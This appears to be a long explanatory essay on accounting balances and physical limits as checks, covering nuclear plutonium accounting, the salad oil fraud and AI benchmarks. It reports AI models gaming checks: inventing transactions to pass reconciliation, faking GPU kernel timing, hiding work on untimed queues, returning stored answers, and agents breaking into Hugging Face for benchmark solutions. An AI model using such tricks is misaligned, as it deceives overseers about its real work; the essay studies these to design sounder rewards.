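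The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the powder directly, and the operator refused. The dispute became public in 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, disclosed the discrepancy. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reported at the time that officials admitted they had known about the problem since 1988. The operator then shut the plant down, cleaned out the old equipment and installed new equipment, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. The balance had revealed the discrepancy, but it took eight years and outside pressure to find out what had caused it.

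The second plant, which reprocessed spent fuel, had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003, the government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). That averages about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year.

*Improvements in Material Accounting at the Tokai Reprocessing Facility* (2003), from Japan's science ministry (MEXT), defines the 206 kg as the difference between what the power stations had shipped and what the plant measured after dissolving the fuel. That difference wasn't MUF in the strict sense. The power stations had calculated their figure with computer models of their reactors, so the comparison was between an estimate and a measurement.

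In April 2003 the government reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. Lyman gives the breakdown:

| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Discarded with liquid waste | 106 |
| Decayed into americium | 29 |
| Stuck to the fuel's metal casing | 12 |
| Still unexplained | 59 |
| Total | 206 |

The ministry attributed the remaining 59 kg to a computational error and ruled out theft or loss, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

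These explanations are physically reasonable, but a thief could use them too. The IAEA warns about "MUF tuners", entries such as waste and radioactive decay that an operator can use to adjust MUF to any value if nobody verifies them. They work like the robot's claim that missing waste has evaporated. Waste is especially useful for this because it is hard to measure. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, published by the campaign group CNIC, lists 5.9 kg transferred to waste and a MUF of 1.0 kg in one part of the country's plutonium accounts. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25% when it balances a waste store. An error of that size in the waste figure would be 1.5 kg, more than the MUF.

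Lyman questions how the government could explain the 206 kg so precisely when the plutonium in casings and liquid waste is so hard to measure. The IAEA was more confident and concluded that nobody had diverted any plutonium. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency expected the corrected figures to match its own data. It had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the plant's liquid waste, so inspectors could check the largest explained amount, the 106 kg attributed to the waste, without relying on the operator. Sampling could not settle the last 59 kg, more than seven significant quantities, because the explanation for it depended on reactor calculations going back to the 1970s.

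## What balanced books prove and what they do not

Nuclear accounts rarely balance exactly, but a company's books should balance to the cent, because bookkeepers enter every amount twice. This catches many mistakes, but not a false transaction, which a bookkeeper can also enter twice. Balanced books are good evidence only if someone also compares them with goods or records that the bookkeeper can't alter.

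### Double entry

In double-entry bookkeeping, each transaction adds a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. Debits record increases in what a company owns and the costs it runs up. Credits record increases in what it owes, in its income and in the owner's stake, called equity. A credit to something the company owns, such as cash, reduces it. Here is the first month of a hypothetical oil trader, in dollars:

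| Transaction | Account debited | Account credited | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner pays in money | Cash | Owner's equity | 1,000 |
| The company buys oil | Oil stock | Cash | 600 |
| It sells the oil to a customer who will pay later | Receivables | Sales | 900 |
| It hands over the oil | Cost of sales | Oil stock | 600 |

Debits and credits both total $3,100. The company now has $400 in cash and $900 in receivables, money customers owe it. These add up to $1,300, which equals the owner's original $1,000 plus a profit of $300.

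*When Debit=Credit* (Renes, 2020) proves that a ledger balances if and only if every entry in it does. Checking the ledger's total therefore adds no information if the accounting software already rejects unbalanced entries.

Renes explains that books balance because owner's equity is defined as a company's assets minus its debts. Physics makes the true flows in a process plant balance, but in a ledger, equity changes to make up any difference. Suppose thieves take $100 of oil before the trader sells it. The books balance whether or not the bookkeeper notices, because he either subtracts $100 from both oil and equity or makes no entry.

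The table shows how various errors would affect the trader's ledger:

| What goes wrong | Debits minus credits |
|---|---|
| The bookkeeper types the debit for the $900 sale as $90 | −810 |
| The bookkeeper enters the debit for the sale but forgets the credit | 900 |
| The bookkeeper types $90 on both sides | 0 |
| The bookkeeper leaves out the sale | 0 |
| The bookkeeper records the oil purchase as office equipment | 0 |
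| Thieves take $100 of oil and nobody notices | 0 |
| The bookkeeper invents a $500 sale to a customer who doesn't exist | 0 |

Only the first two errors break the balance. The invented sale adds $500 to both receivables and sales, which raises the profit from $300 to $800. It works like the false readings on the splitter, where an agent added 10 kg to both the inlet and left meters. An agent rewarded for recorded profit could gain 500 points by typing one false entry.

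The balance does force the bookkeeper to put the false amount somewhere. Renes points out that it ties the profit figure to the list of assets and debts, so neither can change without the other, and that this makes the accounts falsifiable. The invented sale leaves a customer who supposedly owes $500 and never pays. If the bookkeeper records a payment to hide this, the ledger will show $500 more cash than the bank does. Writing the debt off as uncollectable would remove the false asset, but also the $500 of profit.

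### Plug entries

Comparing the ledger with an outside record, such as a bank statement, is called reconciliation. Suppose the trader's ledger shows $400 in cash and the bank statement shows $380, leaving a residual of $20. It might be a bank fee that the bookkeeper missed or a deposit that the bank hasn't processed yet, and an honest bookkeeper would look for the cause.

A dishonest or hurried bookkeeper could make a plug entry, an amount invented to make totals agree. Here the bookkeeper would debit $20 to "miscellaneous expenses" and credit $20 to cash. The ledger balances both before and after the plug, but afterward it also agrees with the bank, so nobody has a reason to look for the $20. One commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, in a discussion copied on frontpage, says that bookkeepers very often create transactions to reconcile the books, but adds that this is not okay.

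A small plug, an entry made to force the books to balance, can hide large errors that offset each other. If an employee stole $10,020 from the bank account and the bookkeeper also failed to record a $10,000 deposit, the ledger differs from the bank statement by only $20. Plugging that difference can seem harmless because finding its cause may cost more than $20.

Plugs would be less dangerous if bookkeepers put them all in one labeled account. Similarly, Renes notes that if an account that absorbs the difference between two ways of measuring value is consistently negative, the company may be overstating its earnings. A small monthly theft would also build up in such an account, as it does in cumulative MUF.

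### Ledgers in different hands

A false entry can balance as well as a true one, yet merchants relied on double entry to prevent fraud. *Double-entry bookkeeping*, a short essay, retells the security researcher Ross Anderson's explanation. The method, which dates from medieval Italy, makes sense in a large firm where a different clerk keeps each ledger. If a cash clerk takes $100 and lowers the cash figure to match, the ledgers will be out of balance by $100 unless a second clerk makes a matching false entry. The owner can check the balance at the end of each day by adding up the totals.

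Computers usually remove this protection, because anyone who controls the computer can change two ledgers as easily as one. The essay suggests that a company would have to keep its ledgers on different computers under different administrators to restore it. That might come naturally to a large multinational, but it would be a lot of extra work for most companies. An AI agent that writes both sides of every entry is in the same position as a single clerk who keeps all the ledgers.

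Separate clerks also can't protect a firm from someone who tells them all the same lie. The clerks in the essay's merchant house record what other people tell them about purchases and sales. If a salesperson reports an imaginary sale to both the sales clerk and the receivables clerk, the two honest clerks will make matching entries.

Auditors therefore look for evidence outside the ledgers. To test receivables, they write to customers to ask what they owe, which would expose the trader's invented sale unless the letter went to an accomplice. They count the goods in the warehouse and compare the count with the ledger, which would reveal the stolen oil. They also check that different people hold and record the assets, so that a warehouse worker who steals oil can't also write it off as spoiled. Like nuclear inspectors, they usually test a sample rather than everything.

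### The salad oil fraud

In the early 1960s, a businessman named Tino De Angelis defeated all of these controls. His company, Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, leased 139 storage tanks in Bayonne, New Jersey. According to Time's *Crime*, by 1962 the company shipped three-quarters of U.S. exports of soybean and cottonseed oil. It paid for its growth by borrowing against the oil in its tanks.

The lenders relied on warehouse receipts rather than Allied's own books. A subsidiary of American Express inspected the oil and issued the receipts, which certified how much was there. On paper, the lenders had physical counts, confirmation from an outside company, and a custodian separate from the borrower.

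In practice, Allied controlled the measurements. Time describes how one of Allied's workers would climb a tank, lower a weighted tape measure and shout down to the American Express inspector that the tank was 90% full. Many tanks were empty, and others held water under a thin layer of oil. Workers also pumped oil between tanks on weekends, so inspectors could count the same oil more than once. The IAEA guards against the same trick by inspecting two plants on the same day.

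An inspector who took the readings personally could also have been fooled. Foerster (2024) recounts that in June 1960 a man who said he worked the night shift at Allied phoned the head of the American Express subsidiary. The caller said that the measuring weight dropped into a metal chamber full of soybean oil, while the rest of the tank held water.

The subsidiary ordered a surprise inspection. The inspectors found every opening welded shut except the measuring hatch, and water in all five tanks they managed to check. When they came back after the weekend, they saw nothing suspicious in the rest. A later report blamed the water on broken steam pipes, and business continued for another three years.

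The subsidiary underestimated the evidence from those five tanks. If one tank in five had contained water, the chance of finding water in all five tanks picked at random would have been 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Even if half the tanks had contained water, the chance would have been only 3%. The inspectors may not have picked at random, but the result still suggested a problem across the site. The steam pipes then served as a plug entry, since they explained the discrepancy and gave everyone a reason to stop looking.

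The subsidiary, which supplied the outside confirmation, also had a motive to accept the explanation because it depended financially on the borrower. Foerster writes that it had made money in only 10 of the previous 19 years. In the late 1950s it had about 500 client accounts, but all its profit came from two companies that De Angelis owned. By Time's account, De Angelis paid it up to $20,000 a week.

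De Angelis also stole blank receipts and forged them, according to MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history*. Adding up the receipts could have revealed the forgeries, but inspecting the tanks more carefully could not. Suppose two banks each hold a receipt for the same 1,000 tonnes of oil. Each bank's books balance, and each bank would find 1,000 tonnes if it checked the tank. Only someone who sees both receipts can tell that 1,000 tonnes are missing.

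Nobody made that comparison, although the numbers were far apart. Time reports that Allied at one point had loans on three times as much oil as its Bayonne tanks could hold, and that De Angelis correctly expected that the competing lenders would never compare certificates. Foerster writes that the receipts were for twice as much vegetable oil as the whole country had. The Reformed Broker's *Warren Buffett vs the Salad Oil Swindler, November 1963* (2013) reports that 51 companies lent Allied money and that American Express could have discovered the problem from the Department of Agriculture's national inventory figures.

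The fraud ended when oil prices fell in November 1963 and Allied, which had bet heavily on rising prices, went bankrupt. According to The Reformed Broker, Allied had only $6 million of the $150 million of oil it should have had as collateral. Foerster recounts that seawater ran for 12 days from the tap of a tank that was supposed to hold $4 million of soybean oil. American Express eventually paid creditors $60 million, and De Angelis was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

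The inspectors, American Express and the lenders could all have accurately recorded what they were told, and their records would have agreed. But much of what they recorded came from measurements that Allied's workers had faked at the tank. The sorting robot also fakes a measurement at its source when it presses on the bin scale.

### Models that forced the books to agree

In 2025 the AI company Penrose tested whether language models could keep the books of a real business. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, used a year of data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' results with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but their errors compounded until balances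 were wrong by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

The models nevertheless kept passing their reconciliation checks. In passages that readers quoted on frontpage, Penrose explained that the models did this by inventing transactions or using unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. One agent, struggling with plus and minus signs, decided to "just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". The models wrote the ledger that the check took as its input, so these entries were a form of input tampering.

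Members of Penrose's team said in the discussion that the errors were more like reward hacking than hallucination. They had explicitly told the models not to game the checks, which made the behavior less frequent at first, but the models eventually stopped following the instruction.

The design of the check made this easy. A team member explained that the reconciliation involved identifying the transactions that add up to the difference between the ledger and the bank statement. An exact match proves little if an agent can choose those transactions freely. Suppose it has 30 unrelated transactions to choose from, each under $1,000. It can combine them in 2³⁰ (about a billion) ways, but their total must be less than $30,000, so there are only about 3 million possible totals in cents. On average, more than 350 combinations produce each total. An agent that can run code, as these could, has a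 good chance of finding one that matches the difference to the cent.

Later records can expose a false explanation. An invented deposit won't appear on the next bank statement, as a real deposit in transit would. Waiting a month before accepting the explanation would therefore make the check harder to pass with a plug.

AccountingBench is a single case study with models now more than a year old. Penrose ran each model three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, so a typical run was probably worse than the published one. Penrose also didn't train the models on the checks. One team member suggested that accounting is well suited to reinforcement learning because intermediate rewards are easy to develop, but rewarding a model for passing checks like these would reward it for making plug entries.

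### Feedback from a ledger

A more controlled experiment found that pressure to balance the books can also make models overlook contradictions. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from fictional businesses, including irrelevant ones as distractions. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the documents supporting each entry, and produce a final balance sheet, which lists what the business owns and owes.

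In 230 of the 710 bundles, the documents contradicted each other and no valid balance sheet was possible. In one bundle, a company used an expired certificate to avoid charging a customer sales tax. In these cases, the correct answer was to report the contradiction, identify its type and leave the accounts empty.

On the 480 consistent bundles, Tumpati and colleagues scored each model's balance sheet in two ways. They checked the one that the model wrote, and they also used software to calculate the one that its journal entries implied. The table shows how often each was exactly right:

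| Model | Balance sheet the model wrote (%) | Balance sheet its entries implied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5 | 46.3 |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7 | 47.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3 | 30.2 |

Four of the models often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet but then added them up wrongly. A ledger is good at catching this kind of error, so Tumpati and colleagues gave three of these models feedback from ledger software. The software compared each model's stated balance sheet with the one computed from its entries and reported any differences, for example that a model had stated current assets of $48,500 when its entries implied $51,300. It didn't reveal the correct answer. Each model then had one chance to revise its work.

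This raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points. But it also lowered the rate at which the models identified contradictory documents, by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Tumpati and colleagues measured these drops on only 23 contradictory bundles, so the drops amount to 3, 4 and 12 bundles. The drop for Gemini was not statistically significant after one round of feedback, but after two rounds it had grown to 22 points and was significant. The result for Haiku is hard to attribute to chance. These results are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in other models, especially the stronger ones available now.

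According to the paper, the feedback pushes a model to reconcile the accounts when it should be questioning the documents. A model that misses a contradiction at first receives a list of differences to fix and no prompt to reconsider whether the documents make sense. This explains why feedback wouldn't help with contradictions, but it doesn't fully explain why feedback did harm. For the rate to fall, models must also have failed with feedback on some bundles they got right without it.

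Nobody trained these models on the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what models would learn from a reward for balancing. But it suggests a risk, because the feedback compared two things the model itself had written, and a model can make those agree without checking either against the evidence. A designer who rewards a zero residual should also reward an agent for reporting that the accounts can't be balanced, and include cases where that is the right answer.

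Balanced books also don't show whether an entry cites the right evidence. On a smaller set of bundles, 52% of Gemini's entries with the correct accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions to cite carefully reduced the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4.

The models found some contradictions much more easily than others. Across all six models without feedback, the detection rate was 98% when a bank statement's closing balance conflicted with its own list of transactions, but only 23% when a company reclaimed tax without the documents to support it. Arithmetic is enough to find the error in the bank statement, but finding the tax error requires knowing what documents should exist. Arithmetic errors weren't always easy to find, since the models correctly identified only 60% of invoices whose totals didn't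 add up.

### Newer models

Models have since become better at bookkeeping. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks at ten fictional companies. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and in July the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of them. By November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. The benchmark had shrunk to 100 tasks by then, which may explain part of the increase.

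In July, no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that even the best newer models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

The benchmark tests competence rather than honesty, but some of the mistakes it found would leave the books balanced. In one task, Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular use, because it mistook a program director's report for the donor's written permission. An entry that moves $15,000 from restricted to unrestricted funds has equal debits and credits whether or not the donor agreed.

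In another task, Muse Spark 1.1 reviewed the costs a law firm had paid on behalf of its clients. The firm's detailed record of these costs matched its main ledger, with both showing a balance of $0.00. But the firm had recorded $23,500 in outside attorneys' fees as its own expense instead of as an asset, so both balances omitted them. Benchek and colleagues found that the model had retrieved the bills but never opened the document that authorized the firm to recover the money. It then treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting, although its task included checking whether the firm had classified its costs properly.

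## Physical limits as a check on measured speed

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, can do only a limited amount of work per second. Evaluators can use this limit to check AI agents that write faster GPU programs. If a program seems to finish sooner than the chip could have done the work, either the timing or the estimate of the work is wrong. But the check can miss an agent that falsifies its program's speed and stays within the limit, and it can flag a legitimate program if the limit rests on a wrong assumption.

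### The shortest possible time

Programmers call a program that runs on a GPU a kernel. Each task requires a certain number of arithmetic operations, and the kernel has to move a certain number of bytes between the chip and its memory. The chip's specifications give the most it can do of each per second. An ideal kernel calculates and moves data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

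minimum time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes ÷ bytes per second).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The kernel has to read two matrices and write a third, and each number takes up 2 bytes, so it moves about 100 million bytes. Each second, Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 990 trillion of these operations and move at most 3.35 trillion bytes. The arithmetic therefore takes at least 0.14 milliseconds and the memory traffic at least 0.03 milliseconds, so no kernel that does the full calculation can finish in less than 0.14 milliseconds. The lab adds that a time very close to the limit should also be checked, because real kernels rarely use the chip perfectly.

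Suppose an agent's kernel appears to take 0.05 milliseconds. The chip could have performed at most 50 billion operations in that time, so almost 90 billion of the required operations are unaccounted for. The agent can't hide this shortfall by changing the chip's specifications or the size of the task, because the evaluators fixed both in advance.

The check can expose a measured time that is impossibly short, but it can't confirm that a longer one is accurate, because a chip can sit idle for part of a run. A measured time of 0.3 milliseconds, well within the limit, could come from a kernel that took that long or from one that took 3 milliseconds but had most of that time left out of the measurement.

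### Hiding work from the clock

Agents have learned to hide work in this way. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write fast kernels. The reward was the speedup, calculated as a reference program's running time divided by that of the model's kernel. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks at once, but the timer measured only the main queue. In the initial training, 82 of 250 kernels (32.8%) moved work to another queue, so the timer stopped before the work was done. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the real speed hadn't changed. Unlike GenProg's sleeping programs, which stayed within a limit on computing time by waiting, these kernels did their computing on queues that weren't timed.

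Other kernels returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the grader checked the answer, after the timer had stopped. Some reused stored answers or made the problem smaller.

Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every queue and to stop only once a finished answer was in memory. When a reward jumped sharply, a second model compared the code with a database of known exploits. The researchers also measured each reward in standard deviations from the average and capped it at 1.5, so a very large false speedup earned little more than a good real one. The final model's average speedup was 3.12, with a median of 1.42.

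They also reran any kernel with a speedup above 3x on another GPU, and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. This removes random timing errors, but if some of a kernel's work goes untimed on one GPU, it will go untimed on the other too.

A huge speedup doesn't prove cheating, because the reference program may be very slow. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write kernels for parts of large language models. Some early kernels returned stored answers and seemed to be more than 1,000 times faster than the reference. After Luo and colleagues banned this, an accepted kernel for a different operation was 1,101 times faster. A hardware limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the quality of the reference program.

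### What caught the cheating in SOL-ExecBench

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such limits. It has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models, all for Nvidia's B200 chip. To calculate each task's limit, software traces a reference program, counts the operations and bytes it needs, and divides those counts by the rates the chip can deliver. The count assumes that a good kernel combines steps to avoid moving intermediate results in and out of memory. The evaluators also fix the chip's clock speed, which matters because a kernel could beat the limit without cheating if the chip ran faster than they assumed.

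The score compares a kernel's time T with a baseline time B and the minimum time M:

score = (B − M) / [(T − M) + (B − M)].

Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50:

| Measured time (microseconds) | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 0.67 |
| 51 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 2.00 |

Scores above 1 should be impossible, so Lin and colleagues treat any time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit. But if the limit is 50 microseconds, an agent could make a 100-microsecond kernel appear to take 51 microseconds and raise its score from 0.50 to 0.98 without triggering an inspection.

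When Lin and colleagues ran their own agents on the tasks, they rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for exploits. The last row of this table is the remainder after subtracting the others:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task called for | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altering the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a queue the timer didn't watch | 100 | 2.5% |
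| Returning stored answers | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

Altering the timing functions is tampering with the reward's code, and moving work to another queue is input tampering. Calculating at lower precision is only gaming, because the kernel really is as fast as measured.

Lin and colleagues credit all 589 rejections to checks made while the kernels ran and to a language model that read the code. They don't report any exploit that the hardware limit exposed. The limit might have caught some of the rejected submissions if the other checks hadn't come first, since the language model reviewed each submission before it ran.

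Even so, the limit left a lot of room for false timings. The agents' median score was 0.73, so a typical kernel had closed about 63% of the gap between the reference program's running time and the limit. Some kernels were ten times faster than the reference but still took more than ten times the minimum possible time. The reported time for such a kernel could leave out 90% of its actual running time and still not fall below the limit.

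Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, used a limit more directly by excluding any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the limit. They argue that a detector built around known tricks will miss new ones, whereas a kernel that substantially beats the limit has probably skipped some of the work, whatever trick it used. They also gave the estimate of the required work to a language model that reviewed the code, and excluded kernels that only called existing library functions. Without these filters, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times higher. That figure covers all the filters together, so it doesn't show how much the limit contributed.

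Some exploits don't involve a false speed. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, lists six kinds of cheating that its researchers observed. Some programs called the existing operation instead of replacing it, and others added a new kernel that did nothing useful, such as adding zero. These programs still do the required work at an ordinary speed, so comparing their speed with a physical limit can't expose them.

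### Correct answers that beat the limit

A kernel can also beat the limit even when the timing is accurate and the answers are correct. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 30 standard scientific computing tasks and inspected every solution that beat the limit. In an early round, four models solved one task 24 to 78 times faster than the limit.

The task was to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The usual method takes 2n³ operations for n points, whatever the distances are. Zhang and colleagues chose the length of each link at random from 0 to 256, which gave every point about 25 links of length zero. These links connected the whole network, so the shortest distance between any two points was zero. A kernel that relied on this could skip most of the calculation.

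Another task was to solve a system of linear equations. The test matrices had unusually large numbers on the diagonal, and five models wrote kernels that start with a guess and repeatedly improve it. This method works quickly on such matrices but slowly or not at all on others. These kernels ran up to 54 times faster than the limit.

Zhang and colleagues classified both shortcuts as reward hacking. They replaced the random network with measured delays between computers on the internet, and the special matrices with general ones. When all the agents tried again, only one solution across the two tasks beat the limit, by using lower-precision arithmetic.

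This is better evidence for using physical limits as a check than the *SOL-ExecBench* results, because these kernels would have passed even with a more secure timer. The verdict on the second task is debatable because the task description had told the models about the large diagonal numbers, and engineers often choose a method to suit the data they expect. Zhang and colleagues' new rule was that test data should resemble real use and shouldn't guarantee that a shortcut wins.

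### When the estimate of the work is wrong

Beating the limit was not good evidence of cheating in the final round of *Omokage*. Of 840 solutions, 118 beat the limit and still passed:

| How the solution beat the limit | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Lower-precision or smaller-range arithmetic | 66 |
| Keeping data on the chip across several time steps | 37 |
| A different algorithm | 15 |

Each of these methods violated an assumption behind the limit. For most tasks, the limit assumed ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's B300 chip can perform at 75 trillion operations a second. The chip also has specialized units that perform 16-bit arithmetic 30 times faster. A kernel can split each 32-bit number into smaller parts, use the faster units and still get an accurate answer.

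The limit also assumed that a kernel simulating many time steps would use the original algorithm and move its data in and out of memory at every step. On one task, Gemini 4 Neon's kernel ran 201 times faster than the limit by calculating the effect of many time steps at once. This legitimate solution beat the limit by more than any solution Zhang and colleagues had classed as reward hacking.

Li and colleagues' model found a simpler improvement of this kind. The task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference program did the full multiplication, including all the zeros. The model's kernel multiplied each row by a single number and ran 64 times faster.

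With the matrix size and chip from the Stanford example, this change would reduce the work from 137 billion operations to about 17 million. The minimum time would then depend on memory traffic and would be about 0.02 milliseconds instead of 0.14. An evaluator who counted the reference program's operations could therefore wrongly flag a legitimate kernel for running seven times faster than the calculated limit.

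Evaluators can avoid false accusations by making more generous assumptions, but larger timing errors then go undetected. Hari and colleagues let their agents use lower-precision arithmetic, so they based their check on the 16-bit rate. On a B300, switching from the 32-bit rate to the 16-bit rate would cut the minimum time for arithmetic by a factor of 30. The reported time for a kernel that used only 32-bit arithmetic could then be 30 times too short and still pass the check, unless memory traffic set a higher minimum time.

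Estimating the work also takes judgment. For *Omokage*, two AI models reviewed each other's estimates until they agreed on all 30 tasks. Human researchers then revised nine of the estimates. For the six tasks with repeated time steps, the revisions changed the limit by a factor of 1.7 to 26. Most of the difference came from deciding whether a kernel has to move its data once per run or once per time step.

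### Testing with different data

Evaluators can also look for shortcuts by changing the test data, which doesn't require estimating a limit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *KernelBench-Verified* after finding a shortcut in one task. The task was to apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so the right answer was always the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever it had the same dimensions as the test inputs. The kernel appeared to run 374 times faster than the reference, PyTorch, the standard AI software library.

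Checking the measured speed against a physical limit would probably have exposed this kernel. ReLU normally has to read every number and write a result for each, so memory traffic sets the minimum time. A 374-fold speedup would be possible only if PyTorch's version used less than 0.3% of the chip's memory bandwidth, which is implausible for a large input.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues instead tested every kernel on four versions of the data: the original numbers, those numbers multiplied by 3, those numbers multiplied by 0.01, and those numbers with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs caught the most failures. They kept the dimensions the same because GPT-5.5's kernel switched to a correct method for inputs of any other size, so a test with new dimensions would have missed the shortcut.

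They also let PyTorch use a faster arithmetic mode that practitioners commonly use. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The fairer comparison accounted for most of the drop. On tasks that combine several operations, it lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new data lowered it further to 0.85. The new data had a larger effect on single operations, where they lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

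After these changes, 453 kernels from the seven models tested still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed the code and agreed on flagging six kernels, four of which a manual review confirmed as hacks. That is less than 1%, but the count leaves out any hack that either reviewer missed. The seven models also wrote each kernel in a single attempt, without feedback on its speed, so they had less chance to find loopholes than Li and colleagues' model had during training.

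### Keeping the clock out of reach

A measured speed can be greatly inflated and still fall below the physical limit, so evaluators also need a clock that the agent can't influence. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete system for serving a language model. A separate program sends requests to that system and keeps timing until the final response arrives. If a kernel moves work to another queue, the response either arrives later or is wrong. The benchmark also measures the language model's accuracy, which should expose kernels that skip necessary work.

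Benchmarks that score kernels against hardware limits still depend on secure timing. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for a different type of AI chip, gives credit for speed only when the evaluators can check the output and confirm that the measured time belongs to the submitted kernel. It also requires the evaluators to keep control of the whole measurement process.

Some evaluators haven't even enforced the physical limit. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues studied live GPU programming competitions with public evaluation code and found that exploits ranging from timer manipulation to physically impossible scores got past the verifier. A correct hardware limit would have caught the impossible scores, but agents that can read the evaluation code could also read the limit and keep their false times just above it.

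## Designing a balanced reward for an AI agent

Designers can build a balance into a reward by penalizing the agent for anything it can't account for. The penalty has to be large enough that the agent gains nothing by hiding things, and the agent must not be able to alter the measurements. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on such a reward, but applying the idea to the hypothetical sorting robot with invented numbers shows which design choices matter.

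### The price of missing waste

The boundary still encloses the belt, the robot and the floor. The designers weigh the waste where it enters and where it drops into the bins, and they close every other way out, such as a drain or a side door. A third scale weighs whatever stays on the belt. All three scales send their readings to a separate computer that keeps the ledger and calculates the score, and the robot can't write to that computer.

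Suppose the belt starts empty, and the scales show that A kg arrived, F kg went into the bins and L kg stayed on the belt. The residual is r = A − F − L. The robot loses c points for each kilogram left on the belt and λ points for each kilogram unaccounted for:

score = −cL − λr.

If the robot hides h kg that it would otherwise have left on the belt, L falls by h and r rises by h. The score changes by

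ch − λh = (c − λ)h.

Hiding therefore raises the score when λ is less than c. If c is 1 and λ is 0.5, hiding 10 kg raises the score by 5 points. If λ is 2 instead, it lowers the score by 10 points.

A smaller λ would be enough if the robot could sort everything. Suppose c is 1, and the robot loses 0.3 points for the energy it uses to sort a kilogram and 0.1 points for the energy it uses to hide one. Compared with leaving a kilogram in view, sorting it gains 0.7 points and hiding it gains 0.9 − λ, so any λ above 0.2 makes sorting the better choice. But if some waste can't be sorted, the robot will hide that waste unless λ is at least 0.9.

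Agents seem more likely to cheat on tasks they can't complete. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find solutions to the ExploitGym benchmark. *Fixed or just hidden?* reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their shared message board.

If λ equals c, the belt reading cancels out:

−cL − c(A − F − L) = −c(A − F).

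The robot then gains nothing by clearing the belt unless the waste goes into the bins, but it can still raise its score by pressing on the bin scale. The belt scale helps detect this, because the false weight makes the residual negative unless the robot also hides a matching amount of waste.

### Charging for a noisy residual

If the scales are as precise as the splitter's meters, the residual has a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg even when the robot hides nothing.

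The designers could charge for this residual in several ways. With λ = 2, a signed penalty charges 2r, so a negative residual earns a bonus. An absolute penalty charges 2|r|. A thresholded penalty also charges 2|r|, but only when the residual is more than 4.8 kg from zero, the cutoff from the splitter's test. The table shows the robot's average score when 100 kg arrives, it sorts 60 kg and c is 1:

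| What the robot does with the other 40 kg | Signed | Absolute | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it all in view | −40.0 | −43.9 | −40.6 |
| Hides 2 kg | −42.0 | −43.1 | −39.6 |
| Hides 10 kg | −50.0 | −50.0 | −49.9 |
| Leaves it in view, after 10 kg bypassed the intake scale | −20.0 | −60.0 | −59.9 |

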